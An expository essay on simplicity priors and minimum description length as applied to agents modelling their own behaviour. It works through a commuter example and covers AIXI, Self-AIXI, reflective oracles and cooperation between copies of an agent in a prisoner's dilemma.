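# Simplicity priors and minimum description length in agents' models of their own behaviour

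## What it means to describe an agent briefly

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a chess program. Some agents also model themselves. They predict and explain their own behaviour and have opinions about what they want. A finite record of behaviour is consistent with many such models, so the agent must choose among them, and one natural rule is to prefer shorter ones. A simplicity prior makes this rule exact by assigning shorter descriptions higher probability before any data come in. The minimum description length (MDL) principle applies a related idea to data already in hand. It selects the hypothesis that minimises the bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to state the data given that hypothesis.

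Simplicity priors and minimum description length both go back to the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently began to measure the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. They studied strings of digits, and the statisticians who followed them worked mostly with tables of measurements. An agent's own behaviour is a stranger subject because the agent is part of what it describes, may care how the description comes out, and can behave differently once it has the result. Before considering these complications, we need to specify what is short when an agent has a short description.

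### The parts of an agent

Suppose a commuter, Ruth, decides each working morning whether to cycle to the office or catch the bus. Her policy is the full rule that determines her next action, or the probabilities of her next actions, from her history of what she has perceived (rain, a full diary, a flat tyre) and what she has done. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) sets out the general scheme, in which the agent and environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment produces a new perception, and the policy determines each action from the exchanges so far. A policy therefore covers much more than a record of behaviour, because it also fixes what Ruth would do in hail or during a bus strike, even if neither ever happens.

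Ruth's self-model is the representation she uses to predict or explain her own actions, preferences or internal states. It might be the sentence "I cycle unless it is raining". That sentence can be wrong, or it can be right about most mornings but not all.

A reward function represents what an agent wants by scoring outcomes or actions. Ruth's might add points for exercise and for arriving dry, and subtract points for arriving late. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead uses a utility function, which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to the history at each step, and sums these values. In Hutter's scheme, the reward comes from outside, as part of what the agent perceives. Ruth receives no such signal. For her, as for most creatures, she or an observer ascribes a reward function to make sense of her choices.

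The planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) place all of a person's rationality and biases in the planner. If Ruth gets soaked once and then takes the bus for a week, although the forecast is good, her caution may be a bias in her planner, or it may reflect her reward function. Many pairs of planner and reward function yield the same policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity alone is not enough to identify the right pair.

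### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

To compare descriptions by length one needs a common form for them, and a computer program is the most general form available. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it in a fixed programming language. In symbols, for a string x,

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x },

where p is a program and U is a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The figure depends on the language, though for any two general-purpose languages the difference stays below a constant that is the same for every string.

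*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares two numbers, each a thousand digits long. The first is a thousand 9s in a row, and that phrase, or a one-line loop, is enough to reproduce it. The second is random, and its shortest description is more or less the number itself. The phrase "a random thousand digit number" is also short, but it fits countless numbers and so describes none of them completely. Self-descriptions can fail in the same way. If Ruth believes "I am unpredictable", her description of herself is short, but it isn't enough to reconstruct what she did on any particular morning.

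Regularity comes in degrees. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. They can be read as the logs of three commuters over a working lifetime, with 1 for the bicycle and 0 for the bus. The first string repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program prints it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability no program much shorter than the string will print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no further pattern. This commuter cycles roughly one day in five, and that fact alone shortens the log to about 7,200 bits, so most of the log is still detail that no rule captures.

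Agents respond to their circumstances, so the useful quantity is often the conditional complexity K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as an extra input. Ruth's log may look close to random on its own, but a program of only a line or two may be able to reproduce it from a record of the rain at eight o'clock each morning.

The Solomonoff prior turns these lengths into probabilities, and it does so by halving the weight with every added bit. A program of n bits gets weight two to the power of minus n. The probability of a string x is then the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x:

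P(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), the sum running over every p whose output starts with x.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, trace the halving to indifference. Suppose a box holds a carrot, an apple or an orange, and a code uses its first digit to separate vegetables from fruit and its next digit to separate the two fruits. The carrot has the code 0, the apple 10 and the orange 11. Someone with no reason to expect one digit over the other gives each digit a half, so the carrot gets probability one half and each fruit one quarter. Short codes end up probable because they leave fewer choices open. (A code with a separate letter for each item would have given a third to each, which is the dependence on language again.)

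The same weights determine predictions. After the string x, the probability that the symbol a comes next is P(xa) divided by P(x). Programs that contradict the record no longer count, and the rest keep their relative weights. If two deterministic accounts of Ruth both fit every morning so far and one is ten bits longer, the longer one still counts in the forecast for tomorrow, but the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much.

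Grünwald cites the proof that no program can return, for every possible dataset, the shortest program that prints it. The Solomonoff prior cannot be computed either, which *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) attributes to its sum over infinitely many programs.

### The two-part code

The computable substitute is the two-part code, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978 in the paper that gave MDL its name. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, call it the oldest of the codes that MDL uses and still an important one in practice. For data D and a hypothesis H, it asks for the H that minimises

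L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number of bits that state the data once the hypothesis is known. For an agent's behaviour, H is a rule and D is the log of what the agent did. The second term is then mostly a list of the occasions on which the rule fails.

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives an ideal version of this in which both lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, which nobody can compute. Practical MDL avoids this problem by giving up the general-purpose language. Grünwald asks for a method of description narrow enough that one can always find the shortest description it allows, and broad enough to capture many of the patterns people would recognise. Ruth might restrict herself to rules about weather, weekdays and meetings. Some regular behaviour would then look like noise. For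 example, if she cycled on prime-numbered days of the month, no rule of this kind would capture the pattern.

A two-part code gives an upper bound, up to a constant, on the complexity of the log. Anyone who has the rule and the exceptions can rebuild the log, so the two together amount to a program for it, and the shortest program can be longer than that by at most a fixed overhead. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* states the general result that the two-part total is never less than K(D) minus a constant. The bound doesn't show how much lower the true complexity is, because there may always be a better rule that no one has found yet.

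The Solomonoff prior and MDL also differ in aim. Sunehag and Hutter point out that Solomonoff's method predicts with a mixture of all the hypotheses, whereas choosing one program as an explanation is closer to MDL. A self-model that Ruth could put into words, or act on deliberately, looks more like a single chosen rule. If she only wanted the best forecast of tomorrow's journey, she would have no reason to discard the other rules.

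### A log of 1,000 choices

Suppose Ruth has a log of 1,000 mornings with a yes or a no for each. Listing them outright costs 1,000 bits. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, supply a way to do better, which they present as a problem of communication. Two people hold the same table of circumstances, but one of them lacks the last column, the one with the answers. The other sends a rule, and then the exceptions to it. Their cost for k exceptions among n cases is

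log₂(b + 1) + log₂ C(n, k) bits,

where b is the largest number of exceptions that could occur and C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing k cases out of n. The first term announces how many exceptions there are and the second locates them. With b = n = 1,000 the announcement takes about 10 bits.

Suppose Ruth has three candidate rules. The first is roughly that she cycles when it is dry. It takes 40 bits and fails on 30 mornings. The second also accounts for early meetings and the darkest weeks of winter. It takes 120 bits and fails on 10 mornings. The third takes 300 bits and never fails.

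| Description | Rule | Number of exceptions | Locating them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | – | – | – | 1,000 bits |
| 40-bit rule, 30 exceptions | 40 | 10 | 191 | 241 bits |
| 120-bit rule, 10 exceptions | 120 | 10 | 78 | 208 bits |
| 300-bit rule, no exceptions | 300 | 10 | 0 | 310 bits |

MDL selects the 120-bit rule. It is 80 bits longer than the 40-bit rule, but its added clauses about meetings and winter save 113 bits on exceptions. The perfect rule is another 180 bits longer and saves only 78 more.

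That last comparison protects against overfitting, which is mistaking the accidents of a sample for a pattern. There are about 2^78 ways to choose ten mornings from a thousand, so 78 bits are enough to pick out any ten odd mornings. A rule that uses 180 bits on the same ten could have been made to fit them wherever they fell. Its fit is therefore no sign that it captures why Ruth took the bus, and its extra clauses are liable to be wrong about future mornings. Quinlan and Rivest make a similar point about decision trees, which classify cases by a series of questions. A smaller tree that makes some errors on the known cases often does better on new ones than a tree that gets every known case right.

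A good fit is weak evidence when the hypothesis is flexible, especially in small samples. Grünwald reports an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt (2000) with two formulas from psychophysics, Stevens' and Fechner's, which relate the strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels. Both have two adjustable parameters. The experimenters generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens' formula fitted better in 67 per cent of the trials, even though all the data came from Fechner's. Later versions of MDL penalize flexibility directly, by measuring how well a model can fit random data, so the penalty does not depend on how someone wrote the rule down.

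Grünwald and Roos observe that choosing the smallest total is formally the same as choosing the hypothesis with the largest product of prior probability and probability of the data. If each bit stands for a factor of two, Ruth begins with odds of 2^80 to 1 for the 40-bit rule over the 120-bit rule. The log shifts the odds by about 2^113 in the other direction, which leaves the longer rule ahead by more than seven billion to one. These odds call for caution because they take code lengths at face value as degrees of belief. Quinlan and Rivest allow the two parts of the total to carry different weights, depending on how strongly one is biased in advance against large theories. If each bit of the rule counts twice, the totals become 281, 328 and 610, and the 40-bit rule has the smallest. They also warn that a wasteful code for rules will favour rules that are too small, and a wasteful code for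 exceptions will favour rules that are too large. The code does not always save space. In their smallest example, a table of 14 Saturday mornings with the weather for each, it takes 14.9 bits to encode the raw column of answers, nine of one kind and five of the other, while a plain list takes 14.

The preferred rule also depends on how much data there is. If Ruth's log grows to 10,000 mornings, with exceptions at the same rates as before, describing it takes about 1,992 bits in all with the 40-bit rule and about 937 with the 120-bit rule. If the 300-bit rule still has no exceptions, its total is about 313 bits, by far the shortest. It has also now predicted 9,000 mornings that nobody had seen when it was written, which a mere record of accidents could hardly do. Grünwald's general point is that MDL is a strategy of choosing simple models while the sample is small, and it does not assume that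 the world, or the agent, is simple. A person with a complicated policy may still do well to start with a simple account of herself and add to it as she gathers more data.

What counts as noise under MDL also depends on the rules being considered. Ruth's ten exceptions are noise if the rules can refer only to weather, meetings and season. If she had also recorded her headaches, one more clause might cover all ten.

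### Short descriptions, short preferences and compressible behaviour

People who call an agent simple may mean that a brief description of its behaviour is available, that the preferences they ascribe to it can be stated briefly, or that its behaviour is regular enough for some short program to reproduce it. In easy cases all three are true, which is probably why people often confuse them.

Orseau and colleagues use three cases from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to compare the lengths of mechanical and goal-based descriptions. A falling stone has a short physical description. One could ascribe to it a wish to reach the ground, but one would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, and the wish would add length without predicting anything more. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally long: "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature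 close to the setting". The third case is a computer that plays games. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, a neural network that chooses strong moves even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while the goal one would ascribe to it, to win at go, takes a few words.

Perfect play at go has a short program: state the rules, follow every possible line of play to its end, and choose a move that leads to the best result. No computer could finish running it, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A perfect player would therefore have highly compressible behaviour as well as a short goal, though any description of it that one could use during a game might still be enormous. The actual network plays imperfectly, and the goal of winning is not enough to reproduce its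 mistakes. A complete description of its moves has to include that information too, either by listing the network's weights or by describing how training produced them.

Armstrong and Mindermann remark that a reward function usually states a task much more succinctly than a policy does. Likewise, "arrive dry and on time" is shorter than a full account of what Ruth does in every kind of weather. But it is short partly because the planner must supply everything the preference leaves out, including how she reads a forecast, how much she trusts it, and how long a soaking stays on her mind. A self-model may also be short only because it omits things. Ruth's 40-bit rule is shorter than her 120-bit rule, but both describe the same mornings, and using the shorter one doesn't make those mornings more regular. Conversely, a self-model can be more complex than the behaviour it describes. A man who simply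 takes the bus whenever it rains may have an elaborate explanation, full of principles that are never tested.

Distinguishing these senses also separates three questions about self-models. The first is whether brevity is good evidence about oneself, that is, whether the shorter of two accounts that fit an agent's record equally well is likelier to predict its next action or to name its real preferences. The second is whether brevity is a reason to change one's values. Ruth would be changing hers if she stopped caring about the pleasant route along the canal because it complicated the account of her, and even perfect success in predicting behaviour would not by itself show that she should. The third is whether a self-model is worth the space and time it takes. Ruth's best rule takes up 208 bits with its exceptions, and she also has to keep the log and consult it. She would still choose between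 the bicycle and the bus if she had never written any of it down, and a thermostat holds the temperature steady with no description of itself.

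## Predicting one's own actions with a simplicity prior

Ruth's choices between the bicycle and the bus form a sequence, and Solomonoff's method predicts sequences regardless of what produced them. An agent that already forecasts the weather with a simplicity prior could therefore use the same predictor on its own past actions, and any theorems about the predictor would still apply. On this view, a person is one more thing for herself to predict, and an unusually convenient one, because no observer can match her record of what she did and what she perceived beforehand.

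The forecast also helps Ruth decide whether to buy a season ticket for the bus, which depends on how often she will ride. She could work out the ideal journey for each morning of next year, but looking at how she usually behaves takes much less work. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that human planning arguably works this way, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will ultimately follow.

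### Solomonoff's bound

Suppose that Ruth's policy involves no chance and that the shortest program for it is 1,000 bits long. The Solomonoff prior gives this program a weight of 2^(−1000). The predictor is a weighted mixture of all programs, so the probability it gives to her whole log never falls below 2^(−1000), however long the log grows. That probability is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to her actual choice each morning. On a morning when the forecast favours the wrong option, that factor is a half or less. More than 1,000 such factors would push the product below 2^(−1000), so the forecast can favour the wrong option on at most 1,000 mornings.

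Solomonoff's bound covers policies that involve chance as well. Let q be the true probability that the agent cycles on a given morning and p the probability that the predictor gives. For a binary sequence,

Σ E[(p − q)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K,

where the sum runs over all mornings without end, E is the expected value, and K is the complexity of the true source, here the agent's policy. Half of ln 2 is about 0.347, so a policy of 1,000 bits costs at most about 347 in total squared error.

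The bound follows from a more general one, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the expected number of extra bits needed to encode events using the forecast probabilities instead of the true ones. The total divergence over the whole future is at most minus the logarithm of the true source's prior weight, which is K bits under the Solomonoff prior. Pinsker's inequality then limits the squared error for a two-way choice to half of ln 2 times the divergence in bits. In MDL terms, an agent that starts without knowing its own policy uses no more extra bits over its lifetime than it would have needed to write the policy down at the start.

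How useful this bound is depends on the size of K. If Ruth were perfectly regular, someone who predicted "50 per cent" every morning would have a squared error of 0.25 each time and would pass the total of 347 after about 1,390 mornings, or some six years of commuting. Until then, the bound allows a predictor to do no better than a coin flip. If Ruth's policy took only 120 bits, the limit would be about 42, and the same predictor would pass it within 170 mornings. Simple agents can therefore learn to predict themselves quickly, although simplicity matters in the proof only because of the prior weight that comes with it.

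The bound holds for sources that drift or learn. Meulemans and colleagues stress that results of this kind do not assume that the future resembles the past, so the bound still applies if Ruth is slowly becoming a keener cyclist, as long as some program describes the change. However, the bound does not limit when errors occur. A policy that switches on the 5,000th morning may cause almost no errors before then and a cluster of them afterwards. The bound also covers only the history the agent lives through, so if it never hails, the bound does not guarantee accurate predictions of what Ruth would do in hail. It also assumes that the true policy has non-zero weight in the prior, a condition known as a grain of truth. This assumption is mild for predicting rain, but much less so for predicting an agent that consults the predictor before it acts.

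### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is the best-known theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's method. It holds a mixture over all the environments that programs can generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates the weights with each new percept. To choose an action, it considers every possible continuation and picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward, using the assumption that it will also choose the best action at every later step in place of a self-model. AIXI treats its own actions as inputs to the environment and never assigns them probabilities, so it cannot learn from experience what it tends to do. A program can approximate the predictions of AIXI's mixture from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value, but Meulemans and colleagues note that AIXI's choices cannot be approximated this way. AIXI's hypotheses include only environments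 that can be approximated from below, so they exclude AIXI itself and any world that contains a second AIXI.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI's planning is wasteful because it starts afresh after each percept and discards the work of the previous step. Game-playing programs such as MuZero save some of this effort by training a network to predict the moves their own search will choose. This works well, but its justification had been heuristic. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues set out to give it a theory in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Their agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its own behaviour instead of searching through all futures.

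The forecast comes from a mixture over policies. Each policy π in some class P has a weight ω, and the mixture, written ζ, predicts the next action a after a history h by pooling them:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h).

When the agent acts, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy assigned to the action, then divides by the probability that the mixture assigned. A policy therefore gains weight if it assigned the action a higher probability than the mixture did. The agent updates a separate mixture over environments, ξ, in the same way when it receives percepts. Catt and colleagues allow various priors for both mixtures but consider a simplicity prior ideal.

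Self-AIXI then computes the value of each available action, which is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes that action now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts, in a world that behaves as ξ predicts. It takes the action with the highest value, so it optimises only its present choice.

Suppose Ruth can rent a locker at the office for a month of 20 working mornings. The locker costs 10 points and adds one point to every morning on which she cycles. Cycling is the better choice on 15 of the mornings, but her record suggests that she will cycle on only 6. If she plans as AIXI does, she assumes that she will make the better choice every morning, so she expects 15 rides and values the locker at plus 5. If she plans as Self-AIXI does, she expects 6 rides, values the locker at minus 4, and does not rent it. She still takes the option with the higher value each morning, so she cycles 15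 times. Once she has updated her self-model on enough of these mornings to predict about 15 rides a month, the locker becomes worth renting.

Self-AIXI improves by choosing an action at least as good as its forecast led it to expect, updating the forecast to include any improvement, and using the updated forecast to choose the next action. Catt and colleagues add that, if the class contains all computable policies, the mixture can represent the procedure of evaluating and improving itself. The self-model could then anticipate the agent's improvements instead of learning about them afterwards.

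Their main theorem states that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. As the history grows, the expected gap between the value of its policy and the best achievable value, both judged by ξ, goes to zero. The proof first shows that the gain from choosing the best action once is at most the distance between the agent's behaviour and ζ's prediction of it. If the agent's actual policy has non-zero weight in ζ, this distance goes to zero, so eventually no single change of action offers a noticeable gain.

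That is not yet enough, since a plan with several unusual steps might still beat the agent's policy. The rest of the proof rules this out. If the expected gain from one step stays below β, the total shortfall stays below

β / (1 − γ(1 + α)),

where γ is the discount factor and α measures how much larger the shortfall may become after an action that the agent would not normally take. With γ at 0.9 and α at zero, the shortfall is at most 10 times β. With α at 0.1 the figure is 100 times β, and once α reaches one ninth the argument no longer works.

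The theorem therefore requires that the true environment is in the class of environments, that Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class of policies, and that α is small. Proving that the two agents earn equal rewards in the real environment, rather than equal values according to ξ, requires a further condition. On the histories that Self-AIXI generates, ξ must come to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI's policy took over. If Ruth never cycles in the rain, for example, she gathers no evidence about how bad it is, and her model may misjudge it for ever.

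It is not clear how often the theorem's conditions hold. Catt and colleagues conjecture that α is small enough except in exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition technical and slightly unnatural, and note that no one had shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments. In experiments with computable approximations, the Self-AIXI version outperformed the AIXI version in three environments and matched it in two. These results are encouraging for self-prediction as a way to save effort, but we cannot infer from five small tasks whether an agent with a universal prior meets the theorem's conditions.

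### Why it is hard to include oneself

Self-AIXI's policy is required to belong to its own class, but adding a missing policy to the class may not meet this requirement. The policy depends on the mixture ζ, and ζ depends on the class. Adding the policy changes the mixture, which changes the values of actions and may change what the agent does. The new policy may then also be missing from the class. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same loop for two players who each add the other's strategy to their beliefs. The solution is a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the class.

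The class of all computable policies is not of this kind. Suppose a commuter asks a predictor which journey she is likelier to make and then makes the other. If the predictor is a program that always gives an answer, her policy is also a program, and the predictor is wrong about her every time. Self-AIXI does not deliberately contradict its predictor, but it also computes its actions from the output of a predictor meant to cover every policy in the class. If that predictor is universal, Self-AIXI's own policy can fall outside the class. Its prior weight is then zero, and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so Solomonoff's bound guarantees nothing.

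Game theorists encountered this difficulty first. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives non-zero prior weight to what the others actually do, a condition they called a "grain of truth". Play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. One very small class of strategies that satisfies the condition comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperates until some chosen round, or forever, and defects permanently once anyone has defected. The best response to uncertainty over such strategies is another strategy of the same type. For larger classes, John Nachbar, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved several impossibility results.

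### Reflective oracles

Wyeth and colleagues construct a large class that does contain its own best responses. They use reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they could not compute themselves. Unlike the usual kind, a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle. Each query specifies a program, an input, a possible output and a number p. The oracle answers yes if the program produces that output from that input with a probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

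This last provision resolves the case of the contrary commuter. She asks whether her chance of cycling is above one half, takes the bus if the answer is yes, and cycles if it is no. Either definite answer would be false, but the oracle can answer yes half the time. She then cycles with a probability of exactly one half, and the definition allows a random answer in that case. Every reflective oracle must answer her this way. She can therefore learn the true odds, though not which journey she will make tomorrow.

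The oracle also handles programs that sometimes run forever without producing an output. Such a program leaves some probability unassigned, and the oracle distributes it so that the total is one. Any program with access to the oracle can then estimate another program's completed probabilities by repeated halving. It queries the oracle on whether a probability is above one half, then on whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the estimate to about a thousandth.

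Wyeth and colleagues define the class of all strategies that programs with a given reflective oracle can implement. It contains every computable strategy, a mixture that gives weight to the whole class, and best responses to beliefs built from that mixture. They also prove that when policies and environments share one oracle, the class of policies contains a version of Self-AIXI. This supplies the grain of truth that Catt and colleagues had to assume. Such an agent should also be able to describe itself without much difficulty. Given the oracle, its program only has to estimate two mixtures and compare the values of actions, so a prior that favours short programs could give it a fair amount of weight.

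The result does not contradict the impossibility theorems because it breaks one of their assumptions. Nachbar's theorem requires that for each randomised strategy in the class there be a deterministic one that always picks actions to which the randomised one gives appreciable probability. Some randomised strategies in the oracle's class have no such deterministic counterpart. At step t, such a strategy does the opposite of what the t-th program on a list of all programs is likely to do. Every deterministic strategy is on the list, so each one at some step picks an action that the randomised strategy is unlikely to take.

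This theory is less realistic because no one can build the oracle. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable: a program can produce estimates that converge on its answers, but cannot determine how close they are. Wyeth and colleagues extend the proof to agents with more than two possible actions. They concede that it is hard to justify the assumption that all players in a game use the same oracle. The assumption is easier to accept for a single agent that predicts itself, because the oracle is then part of the agent's own beliefs, and Wyeth and colleagues expect convergence even if the true environment doesn't use an oracle. Perfect self-prediction by a universal agent is therefore at least consistent, but the proofs establish little about how closely an agent with limited time could approach it.

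### A prior over universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI learns about itself and its environment separately. Its actions change its weights on policies, its percepts change its weights on environments, and neither set of weights affects the other. Meulemans and colleagues instead use a single mixture over hypotheses about whole universes. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the complete sequence of actions and percepts, so the mixture models both the agent and its environment. When the agent acts, it first raises the weight of the universes that made the action probable, and then predicts what it will perceive.

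An agent's own behaviour thus becomes evidence about the world. Suppose Ruth's twin sister lives across town but works in the same building. If Ruth takes the bus on a grey morning, she has reason to expect her sister at the office bus stop that evening, although her choice had no effect on her sister's. Meulemans and colleagues use the term "functional similarity" for a resemblance between the ways two agents decide. It may arise because the agents share an origin, as with organisms that share genes or AI systems that are instances of one base model, or because they separately arrived at the same solution to a similar problem.

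They measure it, for a universe made up of a policy π and an environment ν, by

S = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ],

which compares the prior weight of the pair with the weight it would have if the policy and the environment were independent. The average of S over the prior is the mutual information between the two, or how much one learns about the environment, on average, by learning the policy. Their theorem is that under a Solomonoff prior over universes this average is always positive.

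A simplicity prior favours universes that contain similar agents, because similar programs can be described together in fewer bits. Suppose the agent's program is 1,000 bits long and the environment contains a second agent whose program is equally long. If the programs are unrelated, a description of the universe must include both, which takes about 2,000 bits. If they are identical, the description needs only one program and an instruction to use it twice, which might take 10 bits. The second description is about 990 bits shorter, so the universe with the copy gets about 2^990 times as much prior weight.

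This affects how fast the agent learns. By the general form of Solomonoff's bound, its total prediction loss is at most minus the logarithm of the prior weight of the true universe. This limit is higher by exactly S for an agent that has the same prior beliefs about policies and about environments but treats the two as independent. Meulemans and colleagues caution that both limits may be loose, and they know of cases in which S is very large but the joint and separate priors give identical predictions. An agent with the joint prior may also learn more slowly in universes where the agents resemble each other less than independence would suggest. The researchers prove that the joint prior gives no higher loss on average, but this average weights each universe by the joint prior itself, which is the weighting most favourable to it.

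### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

The practical consequence is clearest in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting gains an agent one point whatever the other does, so under standard game theory both copies defect and get 1 each. An agent with joint beliefs reasons that its copy will do whatever it does. It expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

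An agent may not know that it faces a copy. With these payoffs, cooperating gains a point if the opponent is a copy and loses a point if the opponent is unrelated, so the agent should cooperate when it thinks a copy more likely than not. Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated version in which two identical agents care only about the present round and give a prior probability α to the hypothesis that the opponent is a copy. After k rounds in which both defect, the odds in favour of a copy are

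α : (1 − α) · m,

where m is the probability that a policy drawn at random from the prior would have defected in all k rounds. The agents have behaved identically, which a copy explains better than chance does, and the odds rise as m falls. If α is 0.1, they start at 1 to 9 and both agents defect. Once m drops below one ninth, both begin to cooperate, and they never stop. But if policies that would go on defecting for ever make up more than a ninth of the prior, m never gets that low, and the two copies defect for ever. In either case events bear out the beliefs that brought them about.

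Meulemans and colleagues suggest that MDL reasoning favours a large α, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But this compares the universe that contains a copy with only one universe that contains a different agent, whereas α compares the copy with all possible different agents together. There may be up to 2^1000 such agents with programs of 1,000 bits, and their combined weight largely makes up for the extra length of each. The remaining difference is the number of bits needed for the instruction to use the same program twice. If that instruction takes 10 bits, α would be about one in a thousand, however long the agent's program is.

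A simplicity prior also favours short policies, and "always defect" is among the shortest. If it takes 5 bits, it alone has a weight of about 1 in 32. m can never fall below that, so an α of one in a thousand is far too small. Roughly, two copies in this example learn to cooperate only if "the other one is the same as me" is a shorter message than "always defect". Both are so short that the choice of programming language could determine which is shorter.

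### Evidence and causes

Cooperation with a copy rests on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. In the repeated game, no universe contains a causal link between the players' simultaneous moves. The moves are connected only in the agent's beliefs, because its own move is evidence about which universe it is in. A causal reasoner would not treat its own move as evidence when planning, and it would defect even against an opponent it knew to be a copy. Defenders of causal decision theory point out that the copy's program was fixed before either agent began deliberating, so cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate.

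Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential theory. It allows forms of cooperation that the causal theory rules out, and it suits current predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. Neither reason shows that evidential choice is rational. The first would persuade only someone who already thinks that rational copies ought to cooperate, and the second is only about convenience. They rely mainly on others, including Arif Ahmed and Wolfgang Spohn, for the philosophical case.

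Whether Self-AIXI reasons causally about its own actions depends on a detail of its definition. In one formula for the value of an action, Catt and colleagues weight the policies by the history up to that action, excluding the action itself. Wyeth and colleagues observe that this would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal reasoner. They think the omission is probably a slip, because it does not fit the rest of Catt and colleagues' paper, and they include the action in their own definition of the self-model.

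The difference matters to anyone who worries that a lapse is evidence about their character. Suppose Ruth thinks she is equally likely to be steady, in which case she skips cycling on 10 per cent of fine mornings, or lax, in which case she skips it on 60 per cent. She is tempted to skip today. Under the printed formula, the probability that she is lax stays at 50 per cent while she weighs up her options. Under the corrected definition, it rises to 86 per cent when she considers skipping, and the value of skipping then includes the further lapses it makes likely.

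Under both versions, however, Self-AIXI's action does not change its beliefs about the environment until a new percept arrives. It may treat its choice as evidence about its own future actions, but not about another agent.

| | AIXI | Self-AIXI (corrected definition) | Agent with a prior over universes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns probabilities to its own actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treats an action as evidence about its own later actions | No | Yes | Yes |
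| Treats an action as evidence about other agents | No | No | Yes |
| Plays one round against a known copy | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

### Objections to the joint prior

Joint prediction does not remove the grain-of-truth problem. In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter studied "joint AIXI", which predicts both actions and percepts with one ordinary Solomonoff mixture and plans optimally using those predictions. Meulemans and colleagues report that this agent's behaviour, like AIXI's, falls outside its own hypotheses, and that it fails to learn from some adversarial sequences of actions and percepts. Their own agents avoid the problem by using either reflective oracles or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which is a universal predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can query. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists.

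Another worry is that the ideal version of the agent makes little use of its self-model. When it plans without limit, it looks for the best policy given its model of the environment and ignores its forecast of its own actions, even though that forecast becomes accurate if the agent has a grain of truth. The agent's self-knowledge has an effect only because its actions shift the weights on universes. Versions that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, as Self-AIXI does, need self-prediction because they use the forecast in place of the rest of the plan.

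An agent's prior can also change what the agent has to predict. The complexity of an ordinary environment does not depend on the agent's prior, but a universe that contains the agent includes its policy, which depends on both its prior and its method of planning. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that changing either one changes the universe to be predicted. This makes it hard to say that one prior predicts the agent better than another, since agents with different priors may behave differently. If Ruth adopts a new prior to foresee her journeys, and also plans with it, she may make different journeys, and the K that limits her errors will be the complexity of the new ones.

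## Preferences as a short description of behaviour

Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that an agent wants something if ascribing the want to it gives a short and fairly accurate description of what it does, and that there is little more to having a preference. For example, "Ruth wants to arrive dry and on time" is a short sentence that lets us predict most of her journeys. If this view is right, an agent that finds a short description of its own behaviour in terms of goals has also found out what it prefers.

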